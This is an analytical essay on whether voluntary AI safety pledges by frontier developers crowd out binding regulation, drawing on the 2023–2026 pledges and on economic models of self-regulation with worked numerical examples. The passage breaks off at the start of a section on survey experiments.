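# Whether voluntary AI pledges crowd out regulation

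## What it means for a pledge to crowd out a law

In AI policy, a voluntary pledge is a public promise by companies about their own conduct that no law requires them to make or keep. Since July 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, have signed several such pledges, usually because a government invited them to. They have promised to test models before release, guard against cyberattacks and, more recently, hire outside auditors. Over the same period, legislators in several countries drafted binding regulation on largely the same subjects, meaning legal duties that a public authority or court can enforce. Only some of these bills became law.

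Critics think a pledge takes pressure off legislators, who then drop, delay or weaken a law they would otherwise have passed. This effect is called crowding out, a term from economics, where it usually describes government borrowing that displaces private investment. Defenders think pledges help bring laws about, because companies try out practices that legislators then write into law.

### Between a promise and a law

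Much of what people call self-regulation is more than a bare promise and less than a law. In its fuller form, an industry sets up a body that writes rules for its members and checks whether they follow them. The argument of BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) is that a company can share information with a government without being accountable for anything. Accountability usually takes standards, independent evaluation and some way of comparing a company's conduct with what it promised. (BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes itself, so it has an interest in the distinction. The distinction is sound anyway.)

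A stricter form puts the industry body under government supervision. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules that bind brokerage firms once the government approves them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is the beginning of such a body, but it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight, according to an article in Lawfare. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modeled on FINRA. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) discusses his proposal.

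In co-regulation, a law backs a code. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Companies that don't sign the code must still meet those duties. The code can also affect how lawyers read the statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for a broad reading of the reporting duty, based partly on what the code includes.

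These differences matter because a code based on a statute cannot have stopped that statute from passing. The worry about crowding out applies to promises that have no basis in statute, such as all the pledges in the table.

### The main pledges since 2023

| Date | Pledge | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Test models before release, invest in security, label AI-generated content, share information about risks |
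| September 2023 | White House commitments, second group | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | The same promises |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies at first, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Publish a framework for identifying and managing severe risks |
| September 2026 | White House accord (Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Set up internal controls, hire an external auditor, have a board committee review the results |
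| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others, by press accounts | Ten principles, including human control of AI and safety "by design" |

The 2023 rows follow Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The accord's terms are as reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

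The Dumfries House Principles barely belong in the list. They came out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes their content. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites the BBC for a list of signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation drafted the principles, and its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions only companies whose people contributed. It also says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

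Companies also make promises individually. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Amazon, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each issued or updated a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, took these releases as a sign that the industry was serious about its commitments, and noted that the companies used different names for their frameworks.

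### A claim about what would have happened

To say that a pledge crowded out a law is to say that the legislature would have acted differently without the pledge. The record shows only what the legislature did, so the order of events is weak evidence of crowding out. If companies make a pledge in July and a bill fails in December, the pledge may have caused the failure, or the bill might have failed anyway.

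A pledge crowds out a law to the extent that it lowers the law's chance of passing. Let p₀ be the chance that a particular law passes if companies make no pledge, and p₁ the chance that it passes if they do. The amount of crowding out is p₀ − p₁. If a bill had a 40% chance of passing and the pledge cut that to 30%, the pledge crowded it out by ten percentage points, whether or not the bill passed. The amount can't exceed p₀, so a bill with a 5% chance can lose at most five points. The amount can also be negative, which means the pledge made the law more likely, as the defenders roughly believe.

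"Passes" has to mean "passes by a certain date and at a certain strength", because a pledge can also crowd out a law by delaying or weakening it. Weakening is the hardest effect to establish. American states have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the heaviest approaches to frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law. In September 2026, the sponsors of what they considered the three strongest of these state measures issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. So the pledges did not stop the states from legislating, but they may have weakened the laws that passed. A moderate law may have started as a strong bill that legislators weakened because companies had already made promises, or it may be the result of ordinary bargaining, and only the history of each bill could show which.

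### Broken promises, lobbying, override and deadlock

People often mistake other complaints about AI companies and governments for evidence of crowding out, most commonly the complaint that companies break their pledges. Wildeford recounts that Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then withdrew the promise in 2025. That is a failure of compliance, and it doesn't show whether the promise displaced a law. A broken pledge may even help a law pass by embarrassing the people who said that promises would be enough. A pledge that companies keep could be quite effective at crowding out a law, because it would give legislators a decent reason not to act.

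Lobbying can stop a measure without any pledge. In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order that claimed no mandatory authority over them. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) recounts how a few last-minute phone calls stopped the order. A lobbyist can also offer a pledge as the reason to vote against a bill. A company that uses its pledge to make legislation less likely is heading off a law, which political scientists call preemption. A company can try to head off a law and fail, and pledges can crowd out a law even if every signatory meant well, because crowding out is a result rather than an attempt.

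Federal override occurs when a US federal rule cancels or bars state laws. Lawyers call this preemption too, which causes confusion. A Hoover Institution paper lists a December 2025 executive order against state AI regulation and a March 2026 framework urging Congress to set one national standard. A successful override removes a state law by legal force, whether or not any company has made a pledge. A pledge matters here only if politicians use it to argue that the state law is no longer needed.

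Finally, a pledge can seem to crowd out a law when the legislature was never going to pass one. When the first White House commitments appeared, the linguist Emily Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that the administration might feel "stymied by the split Congress" and want to look as if it was doing something. Three years later, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described a similar situation, calling the 2026 accord a stopgap, with the president opposed to federal legislation and Congress at an impasse. If p₀ is close to zero, there is no law to crowd out, and the pledge is simply the most the government can do.

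However, the pledges made in 2023 could have contributed to the deadlock in 2026 if they made the first round of bills seem less urgent. The claim that Congress would never have acted, even without the pledges, also needs evidence.

### The critics' argument, step by step

Critics rarely set their case out in full. Put together from its usual parts, it runs as follows.

1. A pledge lowers the demand for binding regulation. Legislators, officials and voters who believe that companies have a risk in hand press less hard for a law.
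2. A joint pledge settles at a weak level. Every signatory has to agree to the text, so it ends up at the lowest common denominator, the standard that the least willing signatory will accept.
3. That level persists. Companies build their procedures around it and governments refer to it, until changing it is costly or unwelcome. This is lock-in, or in the critics' word "ossification".
4. Publicity hides the weakness. By advertising promises or partial measures, companies appear safer than they are, which is known as safety-washing.
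5. So the public ends up less protected than it would have been without the pledge.

A pledge crowds out law only if it reduces demand for law. The premises about weakness, persistence and publicity help determine how much the public lost if demand fell, but without that fall they describe a disappointing pledge that did no harm to legislation.

The conclusion also depends on sizes, which the numbered version leaves out. Suppose that a law would give the public b units of protection and that a pledge alone gives v, and suppose for simplicity that the pledge adds nothing once there is a law. Without a pledge the expected protection is p₀ × b. With one it is p₁ × b + (1 − p₁) × v. The public is worse off with the pledge only if

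(p₀ − p₁) × b > (1 − p₁) × v.

Suppose the bill whose chances fell from 40% to 30% would be worth 10 units to the public if it passed, and the pledge would add value only if the bill failed. Without the pledge, the public can expect 4 units. With a pledge worth 1 unit, it can expect 3.7, a small loss. With a pledge worth 2, it can expect 4.4, a gain, even though the crowding out is just as large. The numbers are made up, but they show why the premise that pledges are weak matters so much to the critics. Someone could accept that pledges crowd out laws and still think pledges worth having, if they were good enough and the laws unlikely enough.

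Defenders of voluntary pledges have most directly disputed the premise that pledges persist unchanged. *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, praised the first White House commitments because soft law "can be created and refined much faster" than legislation. The 2026 accord offers a little support for this view. It had no dates when the companies signed it, and about nine weeks later they agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Google's withdrawn promise on weapons complicates both positions, because it shows that a company can change a pledge, but also that the change can weaken it, as critics fear. A more careful version of the premise would be that pledges seldom get stricter without outside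 pressure.

Many critics make a weaker claim than the numbered argument does, namely that pledges are not enough. Asked about the accord, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said the only way to reduce AI's harms was through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". Wheeler takes a similar position in the title of *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, and Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call for swift legislation in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. These critics could all be right even if pledges don't crowd out laws, because a pledge can be far from sufficient without obstructing legislation. Griffin (2023) came closer to the stronger claim in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*. Writing as Mozilla's head of public policy, she compared the industry's behaviour to the "deflection"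 that technology companies had practised for thirty years.

### The rival claim

Defenders of the accord can sound just as modest. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions open. This argument supports self-regulation on its merits, and someone could accept it while hoping that no law ever follows.

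The claim that competes most directly with crowding out is that pledges supply a baseline for law. In Wildeford's account, one company adopts an internal policy, a government then gathers several companies around a common promise, and the practices that prove workable become normal in the industry. If some companies still lag or the practices prove insufficient, legislators can write them into law, a step called codification, and add to them. His precedent is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and federal rules later built on them. Liu (2026) expresses the same hope in the title *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*.

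Wildeford adds that a pledge can gain legal force without a new statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a widely kept promise can become part of the standard of reasonable care. But he does not favor relying on this alone, because he thinks competition pushes companies to break their promises and AI may be moving too fast for the decades-long path that aviation took.

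Politicians have talked this way from the start. In July 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, said he would work to build upon the new commitments, as O'Brien and Miller reported. The 2026 accord states, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Its supporters disagree on how to take that. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The accord may become the basis for a law if legislators listen to Amodei, or the reason they don't pass one if they listen to Sacks.

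The baseline claim is also about what would have happened without the pledge, which its defenders often forget. A law that repeats an earlier pledge's wording shows that the drafters found the pledge useful, but not that the law passed sooner or was stronger than it would have been otherwise. Both sides can be right about the same law. If a statute passed in 2027 copies a pledge from 2023, but legislators would have acted in 2024 without that pledge, then the pledge was codified and also crowded out regulation by delaying it.

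### Three questions for any case

Since nobody can rerun history without the pledge, the practical course is to look for traces that crowding out would leave and that other explanations would not. Three questions cover most of them:

1. Was a law likely before the pledge?
2. Did those who blocked it point to the pledge?
3. What happened to the bill afterwards?

Any estimate of a bill's chance of passing has to rest on evidence that predates the pledge, such as the bill's progress through committee, a government's published timetable, or the known position of whoever holds a veto. Judging that chance afterwards is unreliable because failed bills tend to look doomed in hindsight. A pledge also cannot lower a bill's chance of passing by more than it was to begin with.

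The reasons given by the people who blocked a law are the most direct evidence that a pledge crowded it out, and the easiest to misread. A minister who shelves a bill and cites the companies' promises may mean it, or may have decided months earlier and used the pledge as a respectable excuse. The citation is stronger evidence if the minister was open to the bill before the pledge, and weaker if he or she had opposed every bill of the kind. If the minister never mentions the pledge, that is only weak evidence that it played no part, because people do not always give their reasons.

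If the bill passed on time and at full strength, the pledge did not crowd it out. If the bill had been likely to pass, but legislators dropped, delayed or weakened it and the people responsible cited the pledge, the case for crowding out is about as strong as public records can make it. If the bill had been likely to pass but failed, and nobody mentioned the pledge, then lobbying, an election or a federal override is a more plausible explanation.

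### Two invented cases

A pledge may crowd out a law most effectively before anyone has drafted a bill, in which case there would be no failed bill as evidence. For example, five companies might sign a safety pledge at the technology minister's invitation in a country with no AI bill, and two years later there might still be none. Applied mechanically, the three questions would lead to the premature conclusion that the pledge did not crowd out a law, because there was no bill to block.

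So the questions need looser evidence, such as whether the governing party had promised a law in its manifesto, whether the ministry had begun a consultation and stopped it after March, and whether officials said why. Suppose the ministry had four people working on options for a law, and in April the minister moved them to monitoring the pledge, explaining that the companies had agreed to act. That would be good evidence of crowding out, even without a bill. If there was no manifesto promise, consultation or team, a law was unlikely and any effect was probably small, though not zero, and nobody could measure it.

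In the second case, there is a bill. A company signs a joint pledge in January, and in March it sends its lobbyists to support the bill, which would make the same promises compulsory. It may do this because it bears the cost of keeping them and wants its rivals to bear it too. In June the bill, which had looked likely to pass, fails by a few votes, and several of those who voted no say the pledge has made it unnecessary.

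In this case the pledge very probably crowded out the law, even though the company spent money trying to get the law passed. The question of blame therefore concerns the people who blocked the bill, not the signatories' motives. The conclusion changes if the company supported a mild bill while a stricter one was also before the legislature. The question is then whether the pledge crowded out the stricter bill, and the company's public support for regulation may have contributed to that bill's defeat.

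Companies do sign voluntary pledges while supporting regulation. Microsoft signed the White House commitments in July 2023 and declared its support for regulation the same day. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements less than three weeks before OpenAI signed the voluntary accord.

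## Why a company would pledge in order to avoid a law

From the early 1990s, companies signed hundreds of voluntary environmental agreements, many of them in Europe (Dawson and Segerson, 2003, *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*). Most of the theory about pledging to head off laws comes from economists who tried to explain these agreements. Their models are about polluters, but companies in any industry face the same basic choice. A pledge costs something now, while a law would cost more but might never come.

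### A worked example

Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and has a 50% chance of passing. If the companies do nothing, their expected cost is 50. Suppose they can instead make a pledge that costs 20 and cuts the law's chance to 10%. They pay the 20 whether or not the law passes. If it does pass, they have already done a fifth of what it requires, so it costs them another 80. Their expected cost is 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 28, which is 22 less than if they do nothing, so they pledge.

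The pledge leaves the public worse off. Suppose the law is worth 200 to the public and the pledge 30, and the pledge adds nothing once there is a law. Without the pledge, the chance of a law is 0.5, so the public can expect 0.5 × 200 = 100. With the pledge, that chance falls to 0.1, and the public can expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 200 = 47. The public gains only if the pledge is worth more than about 89, roughly three times what the companies offered, since 0.9 × 89 + 20 ≈ 100.

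The companies would still come out ahead with a better pledge if it cost them less than about 44 and still cut the law's chance to 10%. The law yields two units of public benefit per unit of cost. At that ratio, a pledge that cost 44 would be worth about 89 to the public, which is the public's break-even point. So in this set-up, a pledge can leave both sides better off only if it yields more public benefit per unit of cost than the law would. That is quite possible, since the first precautions are often the cheapest and most useful, and companies may know cheaper ways to reduce a risk than legislators do. But the pledge in the example yields only 1.5 units of benefit per unit of cost.

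If the law's initial chance of passing were instead 5%, companies that do nothing could expect to pay only 5, so a pledge costing 20 would be a bad deal even if it removed the risk of a law completely. A pledge costing 1 might still be worth making. This is why researchers focus so much on the legislative threat, meaning the chance, as companies see it, that a law will pass if they do nothing.

### Making a campaign not worth the trouble

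The example assumes, without explaining why, that the pledge makes the law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an explanation that doesn't require companies to fool anyone. Getting a law passed takes money and effort, and the more companies have already cleaned up, the less a law would improve things. Companies can prevent the law by cleaning up just enough that the remaining improvement isn't worth the money and effort of organising for it.

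Lyon and Maxwell, two of the three, later published a version simple enough to work through by hand, *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004). In their model, an industry can cut its pollution by any amount, and each further cut costs more than the last. A campaign group wants the largest cut it can get, but has to spend money to get a bill before the legislature. It campaigns only if the bill's chance of passing, multiplied by the further cut the law would bring, is greater than the cost of campaigning.

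For example, suppose the law requires a cut of 50 units, the group values each unit at 1, and a campaign costs 5. The industry's cost is the square of the cut divided by 100, so complying would cost it 25.

| Bill's chance of passing | Smallest cut that stops the campaign | Cost of making that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None needed | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
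| 15% | 16.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 | Makes the cut |
| 50% | 40 | 16 | 12.5 | Takes its chances |
| 90% | 44.4 | 19.8 | 22.5 | Makes the cut |

If the law has a 5% chance of passing, the group would not campaign for it, so the industry has no reason to act. At 15%, a modest cut is enough to satisfy the group. At 90%, the group demands nearly everything the law would require, but the law is so likely that the industry may as well make that cut and avoid the rest. Between 15% and 90%, there is a range where satisfying the group is expensive and the law might well fail, so the industry makes no cut and risks the law. Raising the chance of a law can therefore lead to more voluntary action or to less. Lyon and Maxwell present this as a challenge to the conventional view that voluntary action needs a strong threat.

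When the industry does act, the group is better off. At 15%, it gets a guaranteed cut of 16.7, whereas a campaign would have given it 0.15 × 50 − 5 = 2.5 on average. In the earlier example, heading off the law left the public with less than half of what it could have expected. The outcomes differ because Lyon and Maxwell's campaigners know exactly what the voluntary cut is worth and would go ahead with their campaign if it were too small, while nobody in the earlier example checked what the pledge was worth. An informed public would not give up a 50% chance of a law worth 200 for a pledge worth 30, unless the campaign for the law cost more than 85.

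So a lot depends on whether the people pressing for a law can judge what a pledge is worth. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* gives some reason to doubt that they can. In its survey experiments, fairly modest programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter rules.

### The evidence from toxic emissions

Maxwell and colleagues also tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. If companies clean up to prevent laws, they should clean up more when laws are more likely. Nobody can observe the chance of a law directly, so they used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in, reasoning that a larger membership makes a campaign easier to organise. They found that an increase in this measure led firms to reduce their toxic releases.

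This is decent evidence that companies respond to outside pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure came from possible laws. Where many people join conservation groups, a polluter probably also has more customers, neighbours and employees who object to pollution, and any of them could have persuaded it to clean up. Even if companies did act because a law seemed likelier, the finding doesn't show whether their action then made the law less likely, which crowding out also requires.

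A study described in Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* separated the effect of voluntary commitments from that of the threat of regulation. The commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat reduced them significantly. If that holds generally, officials who accept a pledge and then stop threatening a law are giving up the more effective tool.

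### Striking a bargain with a regulator

Companies often negotiate with an official rather than guess what campaigners will accept. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection*, modelled this as a bargain between a regulator and a company, both of whom know that a law may follow if they fail to agree. The company will accept an agreement that costs it less than the law's expected cost. The regulator will accept one that does more good than she can expect from the law. Voluntary measures can be cheaper because the company has more freedom in how it meets the goal, which leaves savings for the two sides to share.

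Segerson and Miceli found that with a single company, there is always an agreement that both sides prefer. The company generally agrees to do more when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the ideal level of protection, but this isn't guaranteed.

A pledge that both sides prefer can still be weak, though. In the worked example, the industry would pay up to 50 to remove a 50% threat of a law entirely, but only up to 5 to remove a 5% threat. A regulator who can offer to remove only the 5% threat might reasonably accept a weak pledge because she has no better option. Her acceptance doesn't show that the pledge is adequate, and the pledge's weakness is mainly the fault of whatever made the law unlikely.

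A company can also commit to better behaviour before negotiations begin. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, studied a case where this weakens the regulator's reason to push for more. They found that whether the public benefits depends on which policy instruments the regulator has.

### Waiting for the company to act

Pledges can crowd out regulation before any company has made one, if officials hold off on regulating in the hope of getting a pledge. This is the central idea of *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015). In the model, a regulator can impose rules on a company whenever she likes. But enforcement costs her money and burdens the company with red tape, so both prefer self-regulation to imposed rules, though the company would most like to do nothing.

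The regulator would wait if she expected the company to act soon, but the company would do nothing if it expected her to wait. If it expected her to step in at once, it would act first, so she would do better to wait. Since no fixed plan works for both, the only equilibrium is for each to act at an unpredictable time, with a rate of acting that makes the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

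Egorov and Harstad derive the two rates. Let s be the yearly value of self-regulation to the regulator, q her yearly cost of enforcing rules, c the company's yearly cost of complying, k its yearly cost of red tape, and r the rate at which everyone discounts the future. Then

rate at which the company regulates itself = r(s − q)/q

rate at which the regulator imposes rules = rc/k.

If r = 10% a year, s = 4, q = 1, c = 2 and k = 1, the company acts at a rate of 0.3 a year and the regulator at 0.2. The average wait before either acts is 1/(0.3 + 0.2), or two years, and the regulator acts first in 40% of cases. If the company had no way of regulating itself, she would have imposed rules on the first day. Doubling her enforcement cost, so that q = 2, makes her more likely to end up imposing rules, because the company knows she is more reluctant and waits longer to act. Its rate drops to 0.1, the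 average wait grows to more than three years, and the regulator imposes rules in two-thirds of cases.

The company gains. The regulator neither gains nor loses, because her loss from the delay equals what she can hope to save on enforcement. Activists lose, because they want protection and don't pay for enforcement. With the first set of numbers, the delay deprives them of a sixth of what immediate rules would have been worth.

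This result reverses when no regulator is ready to act. Activists then have only boycotts, and a company that can commit itself gives them something to campaign for. Egorov and Harstad's example is Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage facility. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by up to 40%, and the company gave in after two months. Here self-regulation helped the activists and hurt the company. In the published version, Egorov and Harstad (2017) say their predictions fit the fact that the United States has more self-regulation and activism, while Europe relies more on public regulation.

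People who want AI companies regulated therefore have more reason to dislike voluntary pledges when a government was about to regulate than when it was not. In the model, even officials who sincerely want protection can end up delaying it. Egorov and Harstad assume a regulator who needs nobody's permission, but passing a law usually takes a majority of legislators, who may never agree.

### Signing without meaning to comply

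Egorov and Harstad assume that a company cannot undo its self-regulation, and Lyon and Maxwell treat the voluntary cut as an investment already made. This assumption fits a factory that has installed a filter better than it fits a promise about future conduct, such as Google's promise not to develop AI for weapons, which it withdrew after seven years. Glachant dropped the assumption in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (2004). In his model, no court can enforce the agreement, and the only punishment for breaking it is that the regulator goes to the legislature and gets the law the agreement had put off.

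A company gives the punishment less weight because it comes later. Suppose the law and the lobbying over it would cost the company 100, and the company treats a cost in the next period as 80% of the same cost today. It will keep any pledge that costs up to 80. If the regulator asks for one that costs 90, the company will sign it and then break it, because facing the law later costs the equivalent of 80, which is less than keeping the pledge or facing the law now. The company will sign anything, since even a pledge it intends to break delays the law. The regulator therefore can't tell from its signature whether it will comply. If she doesn't know how much the company cares about the future, she has to choose between a modest pledge that it will certainly keep and a stricter one that it may not.

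Glachant assumes that the polluter lobbies the legislator who drafts the law by contributing to their campaign, which weakens the law. A weaker law makes a pledge look better by comparison, but it also gives companies less reason to keep their pledges, because the law is the punishment for breaking them.

Glachant concluded in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (2007) that unenforceable agreements can serve the public better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. The conditions in his 2004 draft were partly different, and agreements also did well there when lobbying had little influence and the polluter was patient, or when lobbying had a lot of influence and the polluter was impatient. The exact conditions therefore probably deserve less weight than the simpler point that a company motivated only by the threat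 of a law will keep its promise only while it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

### Leaving the pledge to others

If a pledge heads off a law for a whole industry, each company would like to free ride by letting the others make it. Segerson and Miceli found that free riding can make an agreement less likely, but Dawson and Segerson show that it doesn't have to prevent one.

In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution. A regulator wants to reduce the total from 20 units to 16, and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms don't make this cut voluntarily. If both firms pledge, they share the cut, but if only one does, it has to make the entire cut itself. One firm's profits, after any tax, are as follows.

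| | The other firm pledges | The other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm pledges** | $96 | $84 |
| **This firm doesn't** | $100 | $64 |

A firm that expects the other to pledge will hold out, because it earns $100 that way and $96 if both pledge. But if it expects the other to hold out, it will pledge, because it earns $84 by pledging alone and $64 if neither pledges. So exactly one firm pledges, the regulator gets the full cut, and the free rider earns more than the firm that pledged. When Dawson and Segerson tighten the target to 12 units, the lone firm earns $36, the same as it would under the tax, so it is possible that neither pledges. Free riding is therefore a bigger obstacle to demanding pledges than to easy ones.

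Firms can also free ride after signing. Dawson and Segerson describe a model by Maxwell and colleagues in which every firm takes part but does too little. In AI, this seems more likely than refusing to sign, because there are only a few frontier developers and governments have invited them by name, so a refusal is easy to notice. It is much harder to notice when a company signs but tests its models less thoroughly than it promised, and that company may release them sooner than its rivals.

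Having few companies makes it easier to get them all to sign a pledge, but not to get them to agree on strict terms. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) found that the firm most opposed to controls essentially determines the outcome. A pledge is also worth less to the companies that sign it because a developer that didn't sign could cause an accident that leads to a law.

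### From polluters to AI companies

In these models, a pledge that heads off a law can be good or bad for the public, depending on what it contains, whether the companies keep it, and how strong the threat of a law was. AI differs from pollution in all three respects, mostly in ways that should increase concern about crowding out.

The biggest difference from pollution is that outsiders can hardly observe what AI companies do. They can measure what comes out of a chimney, but a promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities is much harder to check, because the published summary may look the same whether the company ran the test carefully or carelessly. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, campaigners benefit when a company heads off a law, because they stop pushing for the law only if the voluntary cut is large enough. If they can't tell a large cut from a small one, a company can save money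 by offering a small one and describing it well.

In Glachant's model, the punishment is also weaker when broken pledges are hard to detect. If the company in the example has only a 50% chance of being caught, the expected cost of the later law falls from 80 to 40, and the company will break any pledge that costs more than 40 to keep. The external auditors that the 2026 accord requires could make detection considerably more likely if they get real access and someone outside the company sees their findings.

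AI risks also change quickly. In Egorov and Harstad's model, the company regulates itself once, which settles the matter. A pledge about the models of 2023 might not cover what models can do in 2026, so governments and companies have to repeat the process, with another delay each time. The model treats the harm from delay as the public going without protection for a while, which greatly understates it if a delay allows an irreversible disaster. But a law can also go out of date when risks change quickly, which makes it less useful than it seemed when legislators passed it.

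The threat of a law rises and falls with elections, accidents and the opinions of whoever is in office. A company that makes a costly pledge when a law seems likely has less reason to keep it once the bill fails. But an uncertain threat can also lead companies to promise more. Suppose, in Lyon and Maxwell's model, that a bill has an 80% chance of passing if anyone campaigns for it. If the industry knows the campaign will cost 10, it makes a cut of 37.5. If the cost is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12, the industry's best choice is a cut of 40, which is enough to prevent even the cheapest campaign.

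Lyon and Maxwell use this uncertainty to explain why American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s even though the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. Twenty-eight large companies, for instance, had formed the Chicago Climate Exchange and committed to a 4% cut by 2006.

This qualifies the example with a 5% chance, because the relevant figure is the chance of a law over the whole period the pledge is meant to cover. Suppose the chance is 5% in normal times but 65% after a serious AI accident, and there is a one-in-three chance of such an accident. The overall chance is then 25%, and a pledge costing 20 could again be worth making. But the pledge would have to remain convincing after the accident, when people would be least inclined to trust it.

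The models also assume that the official negotiating the agreement wants more protection than the company does. Glachant mentions an exception, a 1999 model by Hansen in which the regulator is politically biased and the legislature wants what is best for the public. The regulator and the polluter can then reach an agreement that suits both and keeps the legislature from intervening. Hansen's model may describe the 2026 accord better than the standard models do, since the president who backed the accord opposed federal legislation.

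If his opposition already made a federal law unlikely, the six companies had little reason to sign the accord to prevent one. They may have wanted to prevent state laws or action by a future Congress, or the accord may have required so little of them that it was worth signing against even a small threat. They may also have had reasons unrelated to legislation.

### Other reasons to sign

Reputation is the most obvious motive for a pledge. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system wants a supplier that won't embarrass it. But a company trying to impress customers wants to look better than its competitors, and a pledge they have all signed does little to set it apart. It would do better to make a stricter promise of its own and pay someone credible to verify it.

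A company may also make voluntary pledges to keep its staff happy. AI researchers are scarce, and some care a great deal about safety. Pledges made for this reason would probably address employees' complaints, and their timing would track resignations and open letters more closely than the progress of bills.

The risk of lawsuits can encourage or discourage a company from pledging. Following a common pledge could help it defend a negligence claim, but if it breaks a precise promise, a plaintiff can quote that promise against it. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would therefore sign vague pledges and keep good records.

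Some executives are probably just worried about what they are building. A company that was really worried would take expensive precautions that outsiders never hear about, and would keep taking them when rivals stopped. It might also ask for a law so that competitors had to take them too. Asking for a law doesn't prove concern, because a law can be good for business. Lyon and Maxwell list raising rivals' costs among the possible motives for a company's environmental strategy, and note that businesses do not always want to head off regulation. Support for provisions that cost the company more than they cost its rivals would be stronger evidence.

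A company that pledges in order to head off a law is likely to do so when a bill is making progress, and to cover much the same ground as the bill. Its lobbyists are likely to mention the pledge to legislators, and it is likely to put less effort into keeping the pledge once the bill is dead. Opposition to a bill that would only make the company's own pledge compulsory looks especially suspicious, but a company that is happy to take the precautions may still object to the paperwork and inspections that come with a law, the cost that Egorov and Harstad call k.

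The best evidence of a company's motive comes when the threat of regulation suddenly drops, because a bill fails or an election goes the companies' way. A company that pledged only to avoid a law should then do less, while one that cared about customers, staff or the risks themselves should carry on much as before. Maxwell and colleagues had emissions data to compare with changes in the threat. Frontier AI is harder to study because there are only a handful of companies, they face many of the same legislatures, and there is no comparable public measure of how much care each one takes. Researchers must rely mostly on lobbying records, leaked or subpoenaed documents and the accounts of former employees, which may well show that a company's policy team and safety team wanted the same pledge for different reasons.

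## Whether a pledge lowers public and official demand for a law

Voters, activists and officials mostly can't tell how effective a pledge is. Experiments are the best way to find out whether a pledge reduces their support for a law. Researchers tell people about a voluntary effort and then measure their support for a compulsory rule. Nearly all of these experiments are about the environment, and their results conflict.

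### How many companies take part

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford, reports surveys of voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often press for environmental rules. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists. The survey of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, a research panel of local officials.

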